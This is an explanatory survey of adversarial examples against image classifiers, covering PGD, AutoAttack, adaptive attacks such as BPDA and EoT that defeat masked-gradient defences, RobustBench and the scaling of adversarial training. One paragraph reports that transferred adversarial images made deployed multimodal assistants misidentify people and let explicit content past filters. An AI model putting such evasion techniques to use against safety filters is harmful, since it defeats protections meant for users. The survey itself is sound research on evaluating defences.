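# Layered and ensemble defences against adversarial examples: how they work and which results have held up

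## What adversarial examples are and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers have studied the problem in neural networks since 2013, mostly with image classifiers, and have proposed many defences. Adversarial training trains a network on these altered inputs. An ensemble combines the outputs of several predictors. Other methods clean the input before it reaches the classifier, and a layered defence applies two or more different defences to the same input. How well any of these seems to work depends on how hard someone has tried to break it, and many defences looked strong only until someone developed a better attack.

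The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, recognised correctly. When they added a pattern too faint to see, GoogLeNet classified the picture as a gibbon. No value in the image changed by more than 0.007 on the network's scale, which is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store.

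The pattern looks like noise but is not random. For every value in the image, the attackers calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and changed it in that direction. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. Even a small image has thousands of inputs, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

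In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show how adversarial examples could harm people. They altered images using only publicly available models, and these also misled deployed systems that can read images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make such systems misidentify a person or let explicit content past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. They used unmodified projected gradient descent, an attack that is nearly a decade old.

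### The limits on the attacker

With unlimited freedom an attacker could simply swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, and nobody could fault the classifier. A test therefore needs a threat model: a statement of how much the input may change, how one measures the change, and what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as a set of permitted inputs. For an original image x made up of n values between 0 and 1, the usual set is

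$$\{\, z \in [0,1]^n : \|z - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where ε is the largest change allowed and p selects the way of measuring it. Most published figures use the ℓ∞ norm, which looks only at the single value that moved furthest. With ε = 8/255, no red, green or blue value of any pixel may move by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, though all of them may move at once.

Even within this limit, an image can be altered in too many ways to check them all. CIFAR-10, the benchmark behind most of the figures in this field, consists of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image holds 3,072 values. Counting only whole brightness levels, each value has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives about 10 to the power 3,780 permitted images around one original.

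Figures from different threat models cannot be compared. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the limit on changes at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They keep separate rankings for the ℓ2 norm, which measures the total (Euclidean) size of the change. They choose limits small enough that the true label should stay the same. They concede that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient, since a real attacker may rotate or recolour the picture.

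Most tests are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence, but not the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw at test time. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

A defended model is described by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer, so testers run attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the published figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified methods prove a lower bound, which is often loose. The two numbers can differ widely. For comparison, RobustBench,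 the field's public leaderboard, lists an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned projected gradient descent, or PGD, into the field's basic test. The panda attack took one step in the direction of the gradient; PGD takes many smaller ones. It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label y. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attack runs like this:

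1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign shows, for each value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed beyond the permitted range back to the edge of that range. This is the projection.
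5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model now gives a wrong label. If it does not, start again from another random point.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed changes and Π for the projection. Suppose a red value begins at 120, with ε at 8 levels and α at 2. Four upward steps bring it to 128. A fifth would give 130, and the projection sets it back to 128. (The attack climbs the loss; it has "descent" in its name because one can equally treat it as descending the negative of the loss.)

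Mądry and his co-authors ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up better for their own CIFAR-10 network than for many other defences. Stronger attacks later lowered that network's reported robust accuracy by three percentage points, but on many of the other defences, a better attack lowered accuracy by tens of points more than plain PGD did.

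### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size α, which a tester can easily choose badly. The other is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. When a model is extremely confident, p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores (its logits) by a large constant can therefore disable PGD completely without changing any of the network's decisions. One published defence came very close to this case, and plain PGD had little success against it until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

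Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step begins at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls, at which point the search resumes from the best image so far. It removes the tester's bad choice of α.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, aiming in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. It is there for overconfident models.
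- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into a chosen wrong class, where the two APGD attacks accept any adversarial example within the limit. It sometimes succeeds where their gradients fail.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that hurt the correct class's score. It is there for models whose gradients are useless.

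DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". With z for the logits and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest of them, its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every logit by the same constant scales the fraction's numerator and denominator equally, so inflated confidence no longer flattens the loss.

The scoring matters as much as the attacks. Take five imaginary test images, of which the model gets the first four right before anyone alters them:

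| Image | Unaltered | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | Counts as robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 5 | wrong | – | – | – | – | no |

Clean accuracy is 80%. An attacker can try all four attacks on each image and needs only one to succeed, so an image counts as robust only if it withstands all of them. Only image 1 does, so the robust accuracy is 20%. Each attack alone leaves three of the five images correctly classified, so any single attack would give a robust accuracy of 60%, as would the average or the minimum of the four scores. To save time, AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

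How much the attacks overlap varies by model. On one defence that Croce and Hein tested, the best single attack left 31.19% of images correctly classified, and all four together left 29.35%. On another, APGD-CE left 89.48% and APGD-DLR left none, so a tester who used only the cross-entropy loss would have concluded that the defence worked well. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, where it came within 0.03 points of the published figure. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein still presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

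### Gradient masking and its remedies

PGD, both versions of APGD and FAB follow gradients. A defence can therefore make them fail without becoming more robust, if its gradients no longer lead to the adversarial examples that still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it can be accidental or deliberate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguished several causes in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence may contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that the gradient differs each time. Or its chain of computations may be so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

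They also listed symptoms a tester can check for. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, since the stronger attacker should never do worse. Random guessing within the limit should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. An attacker who may change the image without any limit should succeed every time, because they can replace the original image entirely.

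For defences that make random choices, the usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT). A gradient from one random draw describes a version of the model that the attacker will probably never meet again. EoT averages over n draws r₁, …, rₙ:

$$d = \frac{\nabla_x L_{r_1}(x, y) + \dots + \nabla_x L_{r_n}(x, y)}{n}$$

Here L with a subscript is the loss under that draw. The attack follows the average d, which favours changes that work against most draws. AutoAttack's version for randomised models uses 20 draws per step.

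Components without a usable gradient call for backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence passes the image through a cleaning step g, which has no derivative, and hands the result to a classifier f. Running the model forward, the attacker uses the real g. Running backward to obtain the gradient, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves much like g. Cleaning steps are meant to leave the image nearly unchanged, so the simplest substitute is to pretend that g does nothing:

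$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attack cleans the image, finds the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more of them, but it still reaches an adversarial example. The substitute for the cleaning step should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker against one defence and failed against another.

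### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

A person designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. They have to decide which component to replace, what to average over and which loss to maximise, and the right choices depend on the defence. AutoAttack instead runs the same procedure on every model.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show that a model's accuracy can be much higher under a standard attack than under an adaptive one. They put a small image-denoising network in front of an existing classifier, froze the classifier, and trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data and at a very low learning rate. The combined model was fully differentiable, yet 50 steps of PGD with five restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few points. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients,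 was still partly effective, so they trained three such models and chose one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, with an adversarially trained classifier behind the denoiser, this ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that used a variant of BPDA to bypass the denoiser cut that to 18.2%. They built the ensemble as a demonstration and never claimed it was robust. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss, and the randomised mode it recommends contains only gradient attacks, which this model resists.

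Two re-evaluations had supported the use of adaptive attacks years earlier. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model. The other two were adversarial training and a closely related method.

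In response, authors began to include adaptive attacks in their papers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, nearly all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks in their original papers. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate across the field. They needed only existing techniques, but had to fit them to each defence, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. Often a defence depended on just one or two of its components, and an attack aimed at those was both simpler and stronger. They also found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone, which casts doubt on the idea that adding layers increases robustness.

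There is a more general reason to attack a defence only once it is complete. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini compares changing a defence after each successful attack to protecting a cipher that shifts the alphabet by choosing a new shift whenever an opponent breaks the old one. Each new shift stops the previous attack, but the cipher is as weak as before. By his count, well over half of more than 200 defence papers already describe a defence that could stop an attacker limited to existing algorithms, so another such defence adds little.

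### How to read RobustBench

RobustBench collects results under fixed threat models, and according to *VanillaBench* (2026) it is still the most widely used standard benchmark for this purpose. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on reported numbers. They accept only models that have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably. The rules also exclude many defences that vote over random copies of an input or clean it step by step, so the leaderboard cannot be used to confirm or refute claims about the excluded ones.

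Each model has an "AutoAttack" score and a "best known" score. The best known score is the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any other recorded evaluation has produced, which makes it the tightest known upper bound, and it determines the ranking. In April 2026, the leading model in the CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255 scored 73.71% in both columns. The second-ranked model had a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA had lowered its best known score to 73.10%. When the two scores are the same, a reader cannot tell whether other attacks failed to lower the score or nobody submitted any.

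Another column carries the warning flag, which marks an AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable. A result is flagged when Square Attack, a black-box attack, lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box gradient attacks achieved. The maintainers devised the flag after encountering k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that even tiny changes to the input scramble the gradient. The k-winners-take-all paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack found 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered that to 7.40%. Another flagged entry adds a component called a neural ODE to an adversarially trained network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% against adversarial examples made on the underlying network, which scores 66.56% on its own. The flag doesn't catch every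 unreliable result. The second-placed model lost its two points without being flagged, and many older rows show only "Unknown".

### Held, lowered, untested

A claimed robust accuracy has *held* if people other than its authors attacked the finished defence under the threat model it was claimed for and could not lower it by more than the few hundredths of a percentage point that extra restarts tend to produce. For a single deterministic network with ordinary gradients, an outside AutoAttack run that produces no warnings is reasonable evidence. A defence with random choices, a cleaning step or several interacting parts also needs an adaptive attack, because AutoAttack has failed on such defences. Even then, a later attack can overturn the verdict.

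The figure is *lowered* if outsiders found enough adversarial examples within the stated limit to reduce it. One successful attack is enough, however many others failed. The verdict should appear with both the original and lowered figures, because a model is still useful after a fall from 71.28% to 64.20% but not after a fall from 52.4% to 7.40%.

A figure is *untested* if only the authors have attacked the defence, even if they used adaptive attacks. Their own attacks are not enough because nearly all of the thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had come with adaptive attacks. An untested figure can still be correct. Sometimes outsiders cannot test a defence because they cannot get the model or the code. When Croce and Hein asked for models to test, several authors did not reply or could supply neither.

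## Adversarial training and the gains from more data and larger models

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct label for each attacked image. It is one of the few defences that survived the 2018 re-evaluation, and almost every model near the top of RobustBench uses it. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the best robust accuracy has risen from 44% to almost 74% since Mądry and colleagues gave the method its present form. Most of that rise came from more training images, and from larger networks and longer training to use them.

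### One step of training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem: among all permitted changes S, find the change δ that raises the loss on image x the most. The outer part is the trainer's: choose weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses a short PGD attack in its place. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, one step goes like this:

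1. Draw a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Attack every image in the batch with ten PGD steps of 2/255, under the usual limit of 8/255. The weights stay fixed during the attack.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the labels of the originals.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

A new attack is then generated for the next batch against the updated network, because a network trained on one fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to resist only those examples.

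Bartoldson and colleagues count the equivalent of 27 forward passes through the network in each step of adversarial training, compared with three in ordinary training. Producing the attacked images accounts for 21 of the 27.

### Changes to the loss and the weights

The best-known variant is TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It starts from the observation that an attacked network's errors have two sources. Some images it gets wrong even unaltered. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an attacker can push them across. TRADES has a term for each, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes as

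$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the network's class probabilities are on the attacked and original images. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is 0.11. The divergence is 0.31, and with β = 5 it contributes about 1.6. The network still classifies the attacked image correctly, but nearly all of the loss comes from the second term, so training pushes the decision boundary further from the image.

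A larger β puts more weight on robustness. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) raised β from 2 to 5, which increased robust accuracy by one percentage point but reduced clean accuracy somewhat. Raising β above 5 did not improve robust accuracy further.

Two other improvements concern the weights. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which becomes the finished model. After each training step, each weight in the copy is set to 99.5% of its old value plus 0.5% of the current network's value, so the copy averages over roughly the last 200 steps. Two RobustBench entries from the same 2021 paper, with the same architecture, score 62.54% with averaging and 61.56% without it. Adversarial weight perturbation (2020) perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction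 that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unshifted weights. This is meant to produce a network whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly, since such networks tend to do better on new images. With extra training data, it reached 60.04%, half a point more than an earlier model with the same architecture.

Newer losses have brought similarly small gains. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, showed that the KL term acts like two losses. One compares the differences between class scores on the two images, and the other is a cross-entropy that uses the network's own probabilities as labels. They adjusted the first so that it would keep contributing throughout training, and based its weighting on whole classes instead of single images. With 20 million synthetic images, their network scores 67.73%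 on RobustBench, against 67.31% for the same architecture trained with TRADES on the same number of images. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proposes another replacement for the TRADES loss. In its author's own tests without extra data, the new loss raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by at least 0.6 points in every setting, and by 1.12 points for a large network on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

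### Training on generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and an adversarially trained network can overfit them. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice and colleagues described how, after a certain point in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. In a 400-epoch run by Wang and colleagues (an epoch here is 50,000 images), robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.37% at the best point, epoch 91, and 45.29% at the end. The two remedies are to stop training early and to find more images.

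In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled photographs to the training data. An ordinary classifier can label them, and TRADES suits such data well because its second term doesn't use labels.

Later work replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so their method added no new photographs. They specified the class of each image before generating it, so they already had its label. For their set of one million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top fifth of each class. For larger sets, they kept every image. Each epoch still had 50,000 images,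 of which 20% or 30% were real, so an epoch took no longer than before.

They then varied one setting at a time. All figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better.

| What changed | From | To | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | none | 1 million | 54.37% → 63.35% |
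| Generated images | 1 million | 50 million | 63.35% → 64.53% |
| Image quality (FID) | 35.54 | 1.82 | 57.78% → 63.35% |
| Training length, with 20 million images | 400 epochs | 2,400 epochs | 63.69% → 67.31% |
| Batch size, with 5 million images | 128 | 2,048 | 63.90% → 65.50% |
| Network, with 1 million images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 63.35% → 65.54% |

The first million generated images brought the largest gain and also stopped the overfitting, so robust accuracy no longer fell towards the end of the run. The next 49 million seemed to add almost nothing, but the run was too short to use most of them, since 400 epochs at 35,000 generated images per epoch draw only 14 million. A large set became useful with longer training, whereas without generated images a run of 800 epochs did slightly worse than one of 400.

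The quality of generated training images matters even when people cannot see the difference. An earlier model reached 60.73% after training on a million images from an older diffusion model with an FID of about 3.3. Wang and colleagues used the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs with images from a newer diffusion model and reached 63.96%, although they could not tell the two kinds of image apart.

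### The record since 2018

The entries below are the main steps on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255. WideResNets are a common type of image classifier, and the two numbers in their names give their depth in layers and then their width. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) compared larger networks with and without extra data.

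| Year | Model | Network | Added images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | extra data | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
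| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

(TRADES trained with a slightly smaller limit, 0.031, or about 7.9/255.)

Each row changes several things at once, so the table alone doesn't show what caused the rise. Comparisons within a single paper are more informative, and in these, extra data made the largest difference. Gowal and colleagues' largest network scored 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them, a difference of almost nine points. Wang and colleagues found a gain of nine points from their first million extra images.

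Model size is the next factor, and its benefit depends on the amount of data. Gowal and colleagues gained 3.1 points by moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 with extra images, but only 0.3 points by moving from a WideResNet-34-20 to the same WideResNet-70-16 without them. The gains from model size, data and training length therefore can't simply be added together. Most of the benefit of a large network is lost when it is trained on only 50,000 images, as is most of the benefit of 50 million images when the training run is short.

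The choice of loss seems to have mattered least. The losses that followed TRADES have mostly gained about a point or less. TRADES itself scored nine points more than Mądry and colleagues' network on the same architecture, but Rice and colleagues got 53.42% with Mądry and colleagues' loss by stopping training early. This suggests that much of TRADES' gain came from how long the network trained rather than the new loss, although the comparison isn't exact because Rice and colleagues' network was twice as wide.

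The balance may be different for other attackers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against visible alterations of unlimited size, such as geometric masks and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate about 13 points lower. The largest models also tended to be trained on the largest datasets, so the two effects are hard to separate, and most of the models had not gone through adversarial training.

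### Scaling laws and a predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much further scale could improve adversarial training. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so that the results would reflect the value of a new image. The study took more than 230 training runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

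They measured the TRADES loss on test images after 40 PGD steps, and fitted this relation:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. (This β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.) The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E′ is what remains when both are infinite. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, with the other two values depending on image quality:

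$$E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}, \qquad B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}$$

Lower-quality images raise E′ and lower B′, so more of the loss is permanent and adding images reduces the loss less. The formula also predicted the losses on two datasets the team had left out of the fit.

The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so someone with more computing power should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. By that standard, the record model of 2023 was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record model, which reached 73.71%, has 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different synthetic images, mixed with one real image for every seven synthetic ones, and training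 took more than 10²¹ operations.

The formula shows why further scaling would help so little. For that model, trained on images with an FID of 1.65, the model-size term is about 0.06, the data term 0.08 and E′ 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, which gives about 74%, very close to the real result. An infinite network and infinite images of the same quality would remove the first two terms and raise accuracy to about 84%. Reaching the predicted plateau of 90% would also require perfect images, with an FID of 0, which would lower E′ to 0.48. A second formula, which models the effect of image quality differently, puts the lowest possible loss at 0.52, or an accuracy of about 87%.

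Approaching the plateau would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is several hundred million times the computation used in the record run, and the details of such a long extrapolation are not very reliable. The study also covers only one benchmark and one family of networks. The more modest conclusion, that doubling the training compute again would bring very little improvement, needs much less extrapolation.

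### When the attacked image no longer shows its class

RobustBench's limits on how much an attack can change an image are meant to keep the image's true class the same. If some permitted changes alter the class anyway, no classifier can reach 100% accuracy on attacked images, and progress should plateau below that. Bartoldson and colleagues checked for such changes in the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their record model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, each picked one of the ten classes for every image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

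The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and each scored at least 21% lower than on the originals. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people and the network made the same wrong choice, because the attack had added features of another class. The rest had become too unclear to identify. Without the 727 invalid images, the record model's robust accuracy on the benchmark is 79.49%.

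Assuming people would have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, which matches the predicted plateau. The match is only limited evidence, because the attack searched for images that fool this network rather than people, and a different network would have led to different images. The three people also worked on the project and knew the dataset, and 32-by-32-pixel images are sometimes hard to recognise even without an attack. Still, 727 images are too many for these problems to explain, and the study makes a good case that the gap between 74% and 100% exaggerates how far the best network is from human performance.

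Training may also use altered images that their original labels no longer clearly fit. The team found that the ten-step attack used in training could make a horse look like something between a horse and a dog. Training would still teach the network to label that image a horse.

### Why these figures count as held

Most of these models are single deterministic networks with ordinary gradients, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test of them, and stronger attacks have barely lowered their accuracy further on RobustBench. Researchers also tested several of their own adversarially trained networks in the CIFAR-10 table with another attack, MultiTargeted. It lowered the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' model from 65.88% to 65.87%, and the largest such drop in the table is 0.13 percentage points.

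Tests by outside researchers are even better evidence, and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table includes some. MALT, a newer attack (Melamed and colleagues, 2024), lowered the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' best network from 42.67% to 42.66% and that of their smaller one from 38.83% to 38.77%. When another team added a component called MeanSparse to the larger network, its AutoAttack score rose to 44.78%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered it to 42.25%, which shows that the leaderboard can record substantial drops when attacks find them.

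There is less evidence for the CIFAR-10 record. Its 73.71% has held up by the standard for an ordinary deterministic network, but the table lists no stronger attack that anyone has tried on it.

### Claims from 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, the newest entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table dated from 2024. Researchers have published improvements since then, but the results below come from their own tests.

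Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model's internal description of a picture, which it forms while removing noise, as well as the images it generates. They add a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier's internal description of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's description of the original. The diffusion model is not used after training, so the finished classifier is an ordinary network that AutoAttack can test properly. With 50 million synthetic images, their version of a vision transformer (a different architecture from the WideResNets) scored 72.03%, against 71.31% without the new term. On ImageNet, at the smaller limit of 4/255, one network's score rose from 54.34% to 56.42%.

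The gain seems to depend on what diffusion models learn, not merely on having a second network to imitate. When Huang and colleagues substituted a network trained to classify noisy images, the result was worse than with no imitation. Their best CIFAR-10 figure is still below the record and is about what one would expect from a modest improvement to a sound method. Other researchers have not tested it, but nothing about the method suggests that their tests would lower the figure much.

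A larger claim needs more caution. Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% after changing only the last stage of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. A classifier normally ends by multiplying the image's features (the numbers into which the earlier layers have turned it) by a set of weights for each class. With z for the features, w for one class's weights and e for the change an attacker causes in the features, the score z·w changes in relative terms by

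$$\frac{\|e\|\,|\cos\gamma|}{\|z\|\,|\cos\theta|}$$

where γ is the angle between e and w, and θ the angle between z and w. In high dimensions most class vectors are almost at right angles to the features, so cos θ is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large. The distance between z and a typical point for the class is much steadier. This explains part of the difference, but a label changes only when one class's score overtakes another's, and a large relative change in a tiny score need not bring that about.

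Distances alone separate the classes less well, so Kai Wang combines two kinds of typical point: a long-run average for each class, and an average over the current batch, grouped by the labels that the original classifier assigns. A tiny change in an image can abruptly move it from one group to another, and Wang acknowledges that this obscures the gradients. Wang therefore proposes a test that runs gradient attacks on two stand-ins, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and then tries the resulting images on the real model. The test also runs Square Attack directly on the real model.

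The 76.4% figure is untested, and there are good reasons to wait for someone else's attack. The smoothed stand-in replaces the real model in the forward pass too, which weakened some of Athalye and colleagues' attacks. The test also gives the unmodified network 74.1%, slightly more than AutoAttack's 73.71%. The second kind of average is computed from the batch, so an image's label can depend on the other images in the batch, which an attacker could also exploit. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

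*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims robustness without any adversarial training, using a network whose internal oscillators start in random states. The paper tests the network with AutoAttack's randomised mode, with up to 100 steps of PGD, and with adversarial examples made on another network. Boytsov and colleagues' deliberately fragile ensemble also resists AutoAttack's randomised mode, so a good score against that attack is weak evidence of robustness. The paper acknowledges that its numbers do not correspond directly to RobustBench's.

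## What adversarial training costs and where its protection ends

Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on unaltered images and protects it mainly against the kind of change used in training. Both limits are hard to see from the two figures usually reported, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, because papers rarely compare the clean accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network, and the robust accuracy covers only one threat model.

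### The cost in clean accuracy

An ordinary classifier gets some of its accuracy from patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. Suppose an image contains one obvious clue to its class, which is right 95% of the time, and thousands of faint clues that together are right 99% of the time. An ordinary network will rely on the faint clues. An attacker who can shift every value slightly can reverse all of them at once, so a robust network has to use the obvious clue, which limits its accuracy to 95%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) proves a result of this kind for a simplified problem, but the proof doesn't estimate the loss on real photographs.

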